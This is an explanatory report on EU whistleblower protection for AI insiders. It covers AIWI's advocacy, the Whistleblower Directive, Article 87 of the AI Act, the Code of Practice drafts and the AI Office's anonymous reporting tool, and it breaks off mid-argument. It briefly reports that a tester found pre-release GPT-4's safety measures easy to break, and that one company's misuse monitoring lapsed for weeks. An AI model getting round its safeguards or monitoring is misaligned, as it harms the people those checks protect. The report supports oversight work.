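# The AI Whistleblower Initiative and whistleblower protection under the EU AI Act

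## AIWI and the EU law on whistleblowers

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a small non-profit project that supports people inside AI companies who want to flag risks safely and legally. It began in early 2024 under the name OAISIS. According to AIWI's *About us*, former tech entrepreneurs Karl Koch and Maximilian Nebl lead the project, and Whistleblower Netzwerk e.V., a long-established German support organisation for whistleblowers, hosts it. The project changed its name in mid-2025. AIWI's newsletter from that July, *INSIDE AI #16* (2025), still went out from "the OAISIS team".

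AIWI's Third Opinion service opened in December 2024. Insiders submit questions anonymously, without confidential information, and AIWI finds independent experts to judge whether the underlying concern is well founded. According to OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024), these insiders work under nondisclosure agreements, a culture of secrecy and uncertain protection if they report. Expert advice cannot provide that protection, which has to come from law. In the EU, AIWI later asked for a secure reporting channel at the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act, and legal protection for anyone who reports a breach of the Act.

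The protection AIWI had in mind already existed for other fields, in a law five years older than the AI Act.

### How the Whistleblower Directive works

The EU law on whistleblowers is *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive. A directive binds member states rather than companies, so each state had to write the rules into its own law by 17 December 2021. An insider who ends up in court relies on that national law. States may give whistleblowers more protection than the Directive requires, but not less.

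All of them had adopted such a law by July 2025, according to a guide for would-be whistleblowers by Koivula and Koch. Koivula is a fellow at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, and Koch is AIWI's founder. They add that a 2024 Commission report found that several of the national laws needed improvement in the range of breaches they cover and in their measures against retaliation.

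The Directive protects people who learned of a breach through their work in the private or public sector. Article 4 covers employees, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, paid and unpaid trainees, and anyone working under a contractor, subcontractor or supplier. It also covers former workers, and job applicants who learned of the breach during recruitment. Protection extends to colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation at work for someone else's report, and to "facilitators", who help a person report in a work-related context. A facilitator must be a natural person, so a support organisation such as AIWI does not qualify.

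The Directive protects reports of breaches of EU law in the areas listed in Article 2, but not warnings about danger in general. These areas include public procurement, financial services, product and transport safety, the environment, nuclear safety, food, public health, consumer protection, and privacy and network security, along with the EU's financial interests and its internal market rules. *Whistleblowing Directive Published*, in the legal journal eucrim, noted when the text came out that this scope is broad but limited to the listed areas.

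Suppose a researcher warns that a company's next model could help someone build a weapon. If no law within the Directive's scope requires the company to address that risk, the Directive may not protect the warning, even if it is correct and important. A "breach" can also be conduct that follows the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, but such a rule must exist. The Directive also does not affect national rules on classified information and legal privilege, or the member states' responsibility for national security.

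Article 6 requires whistleblowers to have had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true at the time of reporting and that it fell within the Directive's scope. They need only a reasonable suspicion, not proof, and the suspicion can concern a breach that has not happened yet but very likely will. They remain protected if an investigation later finds nothing, but anyone who knowingly reports false information faces penalties instead. The scope requirement is easy to overlook, and it means that an engineer needs a rough idea of which law the company may be breaking, something engineering does not teach.

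**Where to raise a concern.** Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee at a company that provides a general-purpose AI model, the kind behind the leading chatbots. The employee finds that the company's cybersecurity does not meet the AI Act's requirements for the most powerful models. The Directive gives this employee three ways to raise the problem.

*Internal reporting* goes through the company's own channel. Every private firm with 50 or more workers must have one. The firm must acknowledge the report within seven days, put an impartial person or department in charge of following it up, and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. It must open the channel to its workers, but it can decide whether to let contractors, suppliers' staff and former employees use it.

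*External reporting* goes to a public authority. The employee may do this without reporting internally first, though member states are supposed to encourage internal reporting where the firm can deal with the breach effectively and the person sees no risk of retaliation. The authority has seven days to acknowledge the report and three months to give feedback, or six in duly justified cases. If it has no power over the matter, it must pass the report on to an authority that does and tell the person so. Someone who reports to an EU body such as the AI Office gets the same protection under Article 6(4), on the same conditions, but the Directive's deadlines bind only national authorities.

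*Public disclosure* means going to the press or publishing the information, and here the conditions are much tighter. Under Article 15 the person must already have reported externally, with or without an internal report before it, and have seen no appropriate action within the deadline. Otherwise the person needs reasonable grounds to believe one of the following:

- the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for instance because the damage could be irreversible;
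- an external report would carry a risk of retaliation;
- an external report would have little prospect of success, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence or because the authority is itself involved.

The ordinary path is slow. An employee who uses the company's channel on 1 September should have an acknowledgement by 8 September and feedback by 8 December. If the company has done nothing by then, an employee who goes to a newspaper is still unprotected unless one of the exceptions applies. The employee must first report to the authorities, whose response can take another three to six months. Koivula and Koch state the condition more loosely than the legal text does, as an earlier report made "internally or externally", and an insider who followed their version could lose protection.

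Article 19 of the EU Whistleblower Directive bans all forms of retaliation, including threats and attempts. Its fifteen examples include dismissal, demotion, a bad reference, non-renewal of a temporary contract, cancellation of a supplier's contract, referral to a psychiatrist, and blacklisting across an industry. The ban on blacklisting is important in AI because the field has few leading employers.

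Such a ban would do little to protect employees if they had to prove why the employer acted, since the employer holds the evidence of motive. Article 21(5) therefore reverses the burden of proof. The employee has to establish that they made a report and suffered a detriment. The court then presumes that the detriment was retaliation for the report, and the employer must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". If a company dismissed our cybersecurity whistleblower for poor performance a month after the report, it would have to give the court evidence of the poor performance. Koivula and Koch name reinstatement and full back pay as the remedies. The Directive itself requires interim relief during the case and full compensation for damage, and leaves the detail to national law.

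Other provisions affect the nondisclosure agreements that worried AIWI's contacts. A person is not liable for breaking a duty of secrecy, including one covering trade secrets, if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. Employment contracts and arbitration clauses cannot waive these rights. However, ordinary criminal law applies if obtaining the information was a crime in its own right, as breaking into a computer system might be.

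Finally, whoever receives the report must keep the whistleblower's identity confidential. Only authorised staff may know it unless the whistleblower explicitly agrees, with a narrow exception when the law requires disclosure in an investigation or court proceedings. When a report is anonymous, even the recipient does not know the whistleblower's name. The Directive lets each member state decide whether its authorities and companies must accept anonymous reports, but it protects people who reported anonymously and were later identified.

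### How the AI Act connects to it

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, dates from 2024, so it could not have been on the Directive's original list. Some later laws, such as the Digital Markets Act, amended the Directive to address this, but the AI Act uses its own Article 87 instead. That article, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* reproduces, is a single sentence providing that the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of the people who report them. This cross-reference brings all the rules described above into the AI Act, from the reasonable-grounds test to the reversed burden of proof.

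Article 87 contains no date. For that one has to turn to Article 113, which staggers the whole Act. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* shows, its general date of application is 2 August 2026, and that date governs every provision for which Article 113 makes no exception. The exceptions are these:

- Chapters I and II, with the general provisions and the prohibited practices, have applied since 2 February 2025, apart from some newly added prohibitions that started on 2 December 2026.
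- Chapter V on general-purpose AI models, together with most of the rules on governance and penalties, has applied since 2 August 2025.
- The main requirements for high-risk AI systems, in Chapter III, start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.
- Articles 102 to 110 have applied since 27 July 2026.

Article 87 is in none of these groups. Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)* lists it in Chapter IX, in a section on remedies. The general date therefore applies, and the Directive has covered reports of AI Act infringements since 2 August 2026.

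That date did not change when the EU amended the Act in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", took effect six days before the deadline and postponed the high-risk requirements. But it amends no articles between Article 77 and Article 95, so Article 87 is unchanged, and its recital 40 restates 2 August 2026 as the general date of application.

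The staggered dates left a one-year gap. Providers of general-purpose models had duties from August 2025, but the article protecting people who report breaches of those duties did not yet apply. The AI Office opened its anonymous Whistleblower Tool during that year, and the Commission cautioned that the Directive's protection against retaliation would "not automatically apply" to reports on the AI Act before 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Some insiders may still have been protected. Koivula and Koch point out that a problem with an AI product can also breach product safety, consumer or data protection law, all of which the Directive covered from the start.

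Article 87 also does not make any of the Act's duties apply earlier. For example, the main requirements for an AI system that screens job applicants do not bind its provider until December 2027, so an insider there has much less to report as an infringement than the August 2026 date suggests. Article 2(8) of the Act, in the consolidated text of Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, which is one reason lawyers can disagree about what the Directive now covers.

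### Who enforces the AI Act

An insider who wants to report externally needs to know which authority can act. The AI Office, the national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor share the job of enforcing the AI Act, according to a Commission statement reported in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Omnibus changed how the AI Office and the national authorities divide this work.

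| Subject of the report | Enforcer |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose AI model | AI Office |
| An AI system whose provider, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model | AI Office, with exceptions |
| An AI system that is, or forms part of, a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office |
| Other AI systems, including those built on another company's model | National authorities |
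| Use of an AI system by an organisation outside the provider's group | National authorities |
| AI systems that EU institutions use | European Data Protection Supervisor |

Under the exceptions in the second row, national authorities supervise certain systems even where one company made both the model and the system. The exceptions cover critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, regulated products such as medical devices, and some systems from police forces, border agencies and financial institutions.

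If a company puts a chatbot on the market that runs on its own model, the AI Office supervises both. If a start-up licenses the same model and builds a recruitment tool on it, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the tool. For staff at the leading AI developers, the AI Office is therefore usually the body with the power to act. In 2025, however, Koivula and Koch expected the strongest protection to come from reporting to a national authority, which could refer the case to Brussels, even though Article 6(4) of the Directive formally promises equal treatment to people who report to EU bodies. Their advice reflects how little anyone knew at the time about how reports under the AI Act would be routed.

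The two levels have not started at the same pace. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order corrective measures and impose fines (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

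Only eight member states had told the Commission of their single point of contact for AI supervision by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing, although the deadline had been August 2025. Denmark still had no national supervisor in the first week of August 2026, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). An insider in such a country can still report to the authority that handles whistleblower reports in general, and the Directive obliges that authority to forward reports it cannot deal with. Until the state names an AI supervisor, however, there may be no specialist authority in the country to receive them.

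## The call for a secure reporting channel at the AI Office

The AI Office had no dedicated channel for whistleblowers until November 2025. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI*, it was unclear before then whether insiders could safely report concerns about the most powerful models to the Office. AIWI had been asking for what it called a "Whistleblower Mailbox", a central channel with the staff and knowledge to investigate reports as well as receive them.

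### Why AIWI wanted a central mailbox

On its policy page, *We fight for your protection*, AIWI argues that legal protection is not enough. A ban on retaliation protects the person who reports a danger, but it does nothing about the danger unless the recipient of the report understands the problem and can act on it. People who expect no response also have little reason to risk reporting. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide to drafting whistleblower laws in the United States, calls the belief that nothing will happen "the primary deterrent to whistleblowing".

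The argument depends on insiders seeing things that regulators cannot. AIWI thinks they do because nobody can predict what form the risks from advanced AI will take, so a regulator does not know in advance what to look for. In an August 2025 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, Koch said he knew of at least one leading AI company whose monitoring for misuse had been broken for three or four weeks after a major release, which an outsider would have had trouble noticing. He thought that such a lapse might already breach the AI Act, because a company that cannot see how people use its model can hardly manage the risks.

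The receiving authority must also be able to understand the reports it receives. Koch asked listeners to imagine a researcher in California who studies the inner workings of AI models, finds something confusing, and must explain it to a state attorney general. He expected companies to fix the clearest violations internally, leaving regulators with the ambiguous cases, which need the most expertise.

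Koch said that by default each EU member state would have its own reporting office, an arrangement that had "not worked well for much simpler cases like accounting fraud". He gave no figures for this, but he estimated that a few thousand people worldwide were in a position to see the most serious problems, and that perhaps dozens of them would ever have something highly critical to disclose. Spread across 27 countries, that is too few cases for most national offices to build up any experience. In mid-2025 some countries had not decided who would receive the reports. Koivula and Koch noted that Ireland, which assigns whistleblower reports to regulators by subject, had yet to designate one for AI.

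The case for a central reporting channel is strongest for staff at the companies that build the leading models, the people AIWI mainly serves. The channel would not replace the national authorities, which supervise many AI systems themselves.

AIWI also expected a good external channel to improve the companies' internal ones. Koch cited figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission showing that more than 70% of the people who came to its large whistleblower programme had first raised the matter at work. He argued that companies handle such concerns better when the law gives their staff a credible alternative.

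AIWI shares the documents that describe its mailbox proposals only on request. Its influence on the channel that the AI Office eventually opened is therefore impossible to trace fully, although AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) acknowledges "limited input" on the channel's policies. The closest public account of what AIWI thinks a receiving agency needs is the guide by Ganz and Koch, which appeared eight months after the EU channel opened. They recommend that an agency have:

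- technical AI expertise, either on its staff or readily available;
- systems that keep both the information and the whistleblower's identity confidential, and a way to report anonymously;
- fixed deadlines for acknowledging a report and giving substantive feedback, for which they cite the Directive's time limits;
- independent investigators who work to clear deadlines and take input from the whistleblower;
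- regular publication of anonymised data on the number of reports, their outcomes and the time taken.

AIWI may not have asked the Commission for all of this in 2025, but the list shows that the organisation considers a well-equipped channel to be much more than a secure web form.

### What insiders told AIWI

AIWI's main evidence came from talking to people in the field. Koch said that its research had included conversations with 170 AI governance researchers and some insiders. It then surveyed staff at the leading AI companies. AIWI made a separate survey link for each company, passed the links on through its network and directly to individuals, and later added a public call for responses. It collected no names or contact details. The survey was still open when Koch described the early results to The Cognitive Revolution:

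- About half of the respondents had low confidence in their own ability to judge how serious a risk was.
- All of them were "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that a government would understand their concern or act on it.
- More than 90% did not know of any organisation that supports whistleblowers.
- 55% worked at a company that claims to have a whistleblowing policy, but did not know that it existed or where to find it.

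Respondents also strongly supported a single dedicated place to report, though Koch gave no percentage. He paraphrased one respondent as saying they would not try to contact the authorities without knowing the right person or agency.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Koch did not say how many people had answered, so "all of them" could mean ten people or two hundred. AIWI spread the links through its own network, so the sample probably leans towards people who already worry about safety or distrust their employer. Koch also mentioned that senior staff seemed less sure of their judgement than junior staff, but said the small sample might explain the difference.

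The result on governments is also weak evidence about the AI Office in particular. AIWI estimates that about 15,000 people work at the frontier of AI in the United States, and respondents there may have had American authorities in mind. But a channel at the AI Office is still a government channel, and insiders who doubt that any government would understand them will not trust it merely because it exists. The survey does support the more modest claim that many insiders do not know where to take a concern.

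The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, had been in that position. In late 2022 he was one of the outside testers of OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release, and found that the version with safety measures was trivially easy to break. It did not occur to him to go to a regulator, and he later said he would not have known whom to approach or how they could have made sense of what he had seen. He consulted friends and then spoke to a member of OpenAI's board. The company then removed him from the testing programme because he had discussed it with outsiders. Labenz is a donor to AIWI and not a neutral witness, but his story shows what can happen when someone with concerns has no obvious place to report them.

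AIWI contributed to several other publications that made related arguments in the summer of 2025. Its *Engagement and Advocacy* lists a policy brief from The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, which described whistleblowers as among the last guardrails against unsafe AI development and thanked Koch and Ganz for their input. It also lists *Internal Warnings, Public Stakes*, an August analysis of how to strengthen EU protections, which Jakub Kryś wrote during a fellowship as a guest author for AIWI's newsletter, with editorial feedback from AIWI. Because AIWI was involved in both pieces, neither independently confirms its case.

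### Non-retaliation in the Code of Practice

AIWI also sought commitments from companies through the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers of general-purpose AI models can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that signed the Code would start following it a year before the Directive covered the AI Act, so AIWI hoped it would provide some protection sooner, while recognising the limits of a voluntary code.

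Independent experts drafted the Code in several rounds and took comments on each version. AIWI led feedback efforts on the second draft and especially the third. It said it wanted the companies' non-retaliation commitments to be "extensive" and wanted staff to be able to rely on them. AIWI shares its comments on the third draft only on request, but the successive versions of the Code are public, and the text on whistleblowers changed considerably between them.

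| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on retaliation | Commitment to follow the Directive | Separate commitment | One example of a "healthy risk culture" |
| What a report can be about | Breaches that the Directive covers | Systemic risks | Systemic risks |
| Who can receive it | The company or the authorities | The AI Office or national authorities | Authorities, and apparently the public |
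| Telling staff about an AI Office mailbox | Yes, if one exists | At least once a year, if one exists | Not mentioned |

The December version, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), was the most detailed. It restated the Directive's main duties and suggested ways to measure whether a company was meeting them. These included awareness activities at least once a year, records of how quickly the company responded to reports, and an anonymous internal channel specifically for concerns about the most powerful models. The anonymous channel would have gone beyond the Directive.

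By March, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had reduced all this to a single sentence, and the drafters had dropped performance indicators from the whole Code. The new sentence was stronger in one respect, because companies would promise not to retaliate against any worker who gave the authorities information about "systemic risks", the AI Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. A researcher who warned the AI Office that a model could help someone build a weapon would have been covered without identifying a breach of the law. However, the promise did not cover a worker who raised the same concern with a manager.

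The final Code has no separate commitment on retaliation. Of the commitments that Zacherl (2025) lists in *Code of Practice*, the closest is to promote "a healthy risk culture". Measure 8.3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives seven examples of signs of such a culture. One is that the company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find. Another is that it does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, if that person has reasonable grounds to believe the information.

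That last example is worded broadly. It covers dismissal, demotion, legal action, bad evaluations and a hostile work environment, and it protects "any person" with information from work for the company, whereas the March draft protected workers. But it is still only an example. The chapter's glossary defines "including" as introducing a required minimum, and the neighbouring measure on resources uses "include" in this way. Measure 8.3 instead lists "examples of indicators" joined by "and/or". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also describes non-retaliation as one example of how companies can build a healthy risk culture.

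A company that fired a whistleblower would struggle to convince the AI Office that its risk culture was healthy, particularly because the chapter is meant to be interpreted in light of its purpose. But the employee could not point to a clause in which the company had promised not to fire whistleblowers, and Measure 8.3 provides no remedy, such as reinstatement. AIWI had wanted a commitment that staff could rely on, and the measure falls well short of that.

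The duty to tell staff about an AI Office mailbox disappeared. Signatories must tell users and other outside parties about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents to the company or the authorities. Measure 8.3 does not require them to tell their own workers about such channels, and the example about yearly notices concerns only the company's policy. If AIWI's survey is roughly right about how few insiders know their employer's policy, many would probably not hear of an AI Office channel unless someone told them.

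The companies that signed this chapter include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They were expected to comply from August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce the rules until August 2026, the same month the Directive's protection began. The Code therefore added little protection for whistleblowers in the year in between.

### The recommendation from the Code's chairs

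On the day the European Commission published the final Code, the people who had drafted its safety chapter issued a joint statement on what else the EU needed to do. In the statement, which now accompanies the chapter, they gave whistleblower protection as their example of a gap in the law and recommended that the AI Office set up a dedicated reporting channel. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), the drafters included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, who chaired the work with Matthias Samwald, and six vice-chairs.

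Their proposal was more specific than anything on AIWI's policy page. They wanted the channel to allow anonymous communication and the AI Office to make sure people knew about it. They also wanted whistleblowers who used it to have the same rights as those who used the national channels, including response times, options for public disclosure and clarity about trade secrets.

The Directive lets whistleblowers go to the press if their report is ignored past a deadline, but its deadlines do not bind the AI Office. With equal response times, people who report there would know how long to wait.

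The chairs also supported a proposal to expand the AI Office's AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. After working with the Office for nine months, they described its staff as exceptional but too few, and constantly facing urgent deadlines. Their account supports AIWI's insistence on a well-resourced mailbox, since the same specialists would presumably have to help assess technical reports.

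The statement was the most authoritative public support for a dedicated channel before November 2025, but it did not bind the Commission. A month later, Koch told The Cognitive Revolution that AIWI was still "pushing relatively hard" for the mailbox and that separate national offices remained the default.

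## The AI Office's anonymous reporting tool and AIWI's assessment

The AI Office opened its Whistleblower Tool on 24 November 2025, four months after the chairs of the Code of Practice recommended such a channel. The online form has an encrypted inbox and accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language, along with supporting documents. Both AIWI and Blueprint for Free Speech described it as the world's first specialised whistleblowing channel for AI.

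### From the report to the reply

The tool is for people with a professional connection to a company that the AI Office supervises. The Commission's FAQ, quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), lists current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders, and members of management or supervisory boards. AIWI adds contractors and suppliers.

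The company can be the provider of a general-purpose AI model or of an AI system within the AI Office's remit. It is less clear whether staff of "deployers", the organisations that use AI systems in their work, can also use the tool. The European Commission mentions only providers on the tool's own page, but its *AI Act complaints tool* describes the reporting tool as open to people connected to "AI providers or deployers". Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, also includes deployers in *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*. The discrepancy probably affects few people, because national authorities supervise most organisations that only use AI.

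Reports do not have to allege that a company broke the law. At launch, the AI Office also welcomed information on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". A researcher who thinks a model is dangerous but cannot say which article of the AI Act it breaches can therefore report the concern, and AIWI expects the AI Office to assess it and respond. But legal protection is narrower and still depends on reasonable grounds to suspect a breach that the Directive covers.

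By August 2026, the tool was one of three ways to report to the AI Office. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* compared them.

| Route | Who can use it | What it covers | Name required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Tool | People with a professional connection to the company | General-purpose models, and AI systems in the AI Office's remit | No |
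| Complaints tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems in the AI Office's remit, but not the duties of model providers | Yes |
| Channel for downstream providers | Companies that build AI systems on another company's model | The duties of model providers | Yes |

Of the three routes, only the Whistleblower Tool lets someone report anonymously that a model provider neglected its cybersecurity or its assessment of systemic risks. A campaign group cannot use the complaints tool to make this allegation. Companies that build on the model can make it through their own channel, but they have to identify themselves when complaining about a supplier they depend on.

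Through the tool's inbox, the AI Office can ask follow-up questions, and the sender can answer them and check on the report's progress without giving a name. This is particularly useful for technical reports, since the first message will rarely contain everything an expert needs to judge the problem.

Encryption does not protect a sender who writes the report on a monitored company laptop. Koivula and Koch advise insiders to use personal devices, even when they are only researching their options. The contents of a report can also identify its author, for example if it describes a test that only five people knew about.

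According to AIWI, three dedicated staff members receive all reports, and they need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. The European Commission refers to documented internal procedures for protecting whistleblowers' identities.

The channel for downstream providers is much less private. According to PPC Land, its privacy statement says that other Commission departments, national authorities and outside experts may receive personal data from a complaint, and that the accused company can read the file to defend itself. The Commission keeps the data for ten years after closing the file. In its commentary, AIWI does not discuss how the Whistleblower Tool's consent rule would work if a report became evidence in a case and the company asked to see it.

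According to eucrim, the AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days and tells the sender within fourteen working days whether it is competent to handle the case. It gives feedback on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. AIWI describes the first deadline as "7 days" and does not mention the fourteen-day deadline.

Someone who filed a report on 1 September 2026 would expect confirmation by 10 September according to eucrim, or by 8 September according to AIWI. The decision on competence would be due by 21 September, and feedback in early December, or in early March 2027 in exceptional cases. The AI Office set these deadlines itself because the Directive's deadlines do not bind EU bodies.

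Some reports will be about companies or systems that the AI Office does not supervise, such as a recruitment tool that a start-up built on another company's model. AIWI wrote that the AI Office would refer such cases to the appropriate channel in a member state. Blueprint for Free Speech wrote that the office would tell the sender when a national agency was the better recipient, which suggests that the sender may have to file again. Filing again could be a problem for anonymous whistleblowers, because some national authorities do not accept anonymous reports. The Commission promises to ask named complainants for consent before referring their complaints.

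### AIWI's verdict

AIWI published its assessment on the day the tool launched and called the launch "excellent news". At the end of the assessment, AIWI disclosed that it was a "contributing stakeholder" that had provided expertise while the AI Office drafted the tool's policies and communications. It later named three features of the tool that were consistent with its recommendations: anonymous reporting, confidentiality modelled on the Directive, and a dedicated team to receive reports. The assessment praises all three, so although its praise may well be deserved, much of it is for features AIWI itself recommended.

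AIWI's main argument was that the AI Office had voluntarily adopted the confidentiality standards that the Directive sets for national authorities, a step AIWI called "unprecedented for EU-level bodies". AIWI therefore ranked the tool above the Commission's channels for the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits how the largest technology companies can use their market power, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which deals with harmful content and other risks on online platforms.

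The ranking is largely justified, but not by anonymity or encryption, which the older tools also offer. The European Commission's *Whistleblower tool* page for the DMA and its DSA counterpart, *Securing the Digital Space*, refer to the data protection law for EU institutions but don't mention the Directive's confidentiality standards or a deadline for replying to the whistleblower.

The researchers Hinck and van den Boom studied the DMA tool, found no clear obligation on the Commission to follow up a report, and wrote that the tool "functions like a black hole". The AI Office's deadlines address that complaint, at least formally. The researchers also wanted the Commission to state how much information it needs before it will act on an anonymous report, and to let whistleblowers take part in the resulting proceedings, but the Commission's page for the AI tool offers neither.

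The DMA tool had a legal advantage when AIWI made the comparison, because the Directive already covered reports of DMA breaches. People reporting breaches of the AI Act had to rely mainly on confidentiality until August 2026. AIWI's ranking is fair for confidentiality and follow-up, but not for legal protection at the time. AIWI compared the tool with only two other channels, which is not enough to establish its claim that the commitment was unprecedented among all EU bodies.

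AIWI expected the tool to have effects beyond individual reports. For example, it thought companies would have to tell their staff about the AI Office's channel. The Code of Practice does not require this, but the Directive requires firms with an internal channel to give clear information on how to report externally, including to EU bodies where relevant.

AIWI also hoped that insiders who were unsure whether to worry would use the tool to get an expert opinion. Many respondents to its survey doubted their own judgement, so this could be one of the tool's more important uses. AIWI's own Third Opinion service offers something similar, but the AI Office can also intervene.

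AIWI was more cautious about how the tool would perform. It based its commentary on the public information available on launch day and wrote that it could not verify the protections in practice. It urged insiders to consult a lawyer before filing, and asked the AI Office to carry out its planned training and handle the first cases with particular care. The only other limitation it named, besides the gaps in protection against retaliation, was that the AI Office's ability to enforce the law "remains to be proven in practice".

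Blueprint for Free Speech was similarly positive, though it too had campaigned for such a channel and so was not neutral. It urged other countries to follow the Commission's example and said that California's AI law, SB 53, did not meet the same standard. AIWI was more hopeful about California. It thought the AI Office's tool could serve as a template for the channel that the state's attorney general was due to set up.

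Blueprint also argued that a reporting channel for AI needs enough staff who understand the technical issues. In November 2025, AIWI had less evidence about the tool's staffing than about any other part of it.

### Whether the AI Office can act on reports

Three people may be enough to read the reports, but investigating them takes other skills. If an insider alleges that a company misrepresented the results of a safety test, someone at the AI Office has to understand the test. Much of the expertise needed for this is in the office's AI safety unit.

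Around the end of 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 staff at the AI Office, of whom only about 30 worked specifically on implementing the AI Act. He wanted more than 200. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that hiring was difficult and that at least two people left in 2025 for the UK's AI Security Institute. The British institute had started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported that, in the month the tool opened, the AI Office was planning to hire another 53 people to centralise enforcement and run a testing scheme for companies.

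By 2026 the AI Office had grown to more than 140 people, including over 40 in the safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds. Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen gave these figures in a parliamentary reply before August, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

Press counts from later in the year are similar or slightly lower. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people in July. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times put the safety unit at about 40 in September. The Code's chairs had recommended 100.

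Eight think tanks have since asked the Commission to expand the team from 36 to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), an article on a Czech website. The article predicts that such a small team will respond to complaints rather than check companies systematically. If so, a well-documented report from an insider could strongly influence which companies the AI Office examines.

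The AI Office also has more to supervise than it did when AIWI wrote its assessment. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI extended the AI Office's authority to AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains. These platforms include Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, LinkedIn and TikTok, according to PPC Land.

The Commission bases eligibility for the Whistleblower Tool on this remit, so many people who work outside AI laboratories can now use it. For example, an engineer who works on an AI system inside Instagram can report to the AI Office.

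The boundaries of the AI Office's remit are not easy to follow, however. PPC Land found that the Commission's complaints tool left out the amended Act's exceptions for systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. An insider at a bank who relied on the tool could report to the wrong authority.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office new powers to inspect a company's premises, accept binding commitments, and impose fines and periodic penalties, which PPC Land puts at up to 5% of average daily turnover. Inspections could be especially useful after a whistleblower's report, because an insider can tell inspectors which documents to ask for.

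So far, the AI Office's publicly known enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models has consisted mainly of questions. Its first formal requests, in August 2026, included extra questions for the providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many had occurred and what the companies had changed in response. Voss said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk.

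The Future Society and other groups made a related criticism in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises. The most demanding duties in the AI Act rely on companies' own declarations, and the letter asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them. More specialists would help, and so would insiders, who may know that a declaration is false before any evaluator has tested the model.

It is not publicly known whether a whistleblower prompted any of the AI Office's questions. The European Commission gives no figures on the tool's page for reports received, referred or investigated. Ganz and Koch want agencies to publish this kind of data.

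Without these figures, it is also hard to judge whether three staff members are enough. Three people could easily read the few highly critical reports that Koch expected, but the tool also accepts less serious concerns, and since July 2026 it has been open to staff at the largest online platforms. Until the Commission publishes figures, outsiders cannot check whether the AI Office is meeting its own deadlines.

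## The gaps in legal protection that AIWI identified

From 24 November 2025 to 2 August 2026, the AI Office accepted reports of AI Act breaches from people who had no assured protection against retaliation. The Office promised confidentiality, but an employer who found out or guessed who had written a report might be free to dismiss that person. AIWI warned insiders about this on the day the reporting tool opened. It added, correctly, that retaliation becomes a risk only once the employer knows the whistleblower's identity. In a small specialist team, however, a manager may be able to work that out without a leak.

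In the same commentary, AIWI suggested that the law already protected more people than the Commission said.

### The product safety argument

AIWI put this argument in a single sentence. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. The Directive protects people who report breaches of EU product safety law.
2. The AI Act is a product safety law.
3. The Directive therefore protected people who reported breaches of the AI Act even before Article 87 applied.

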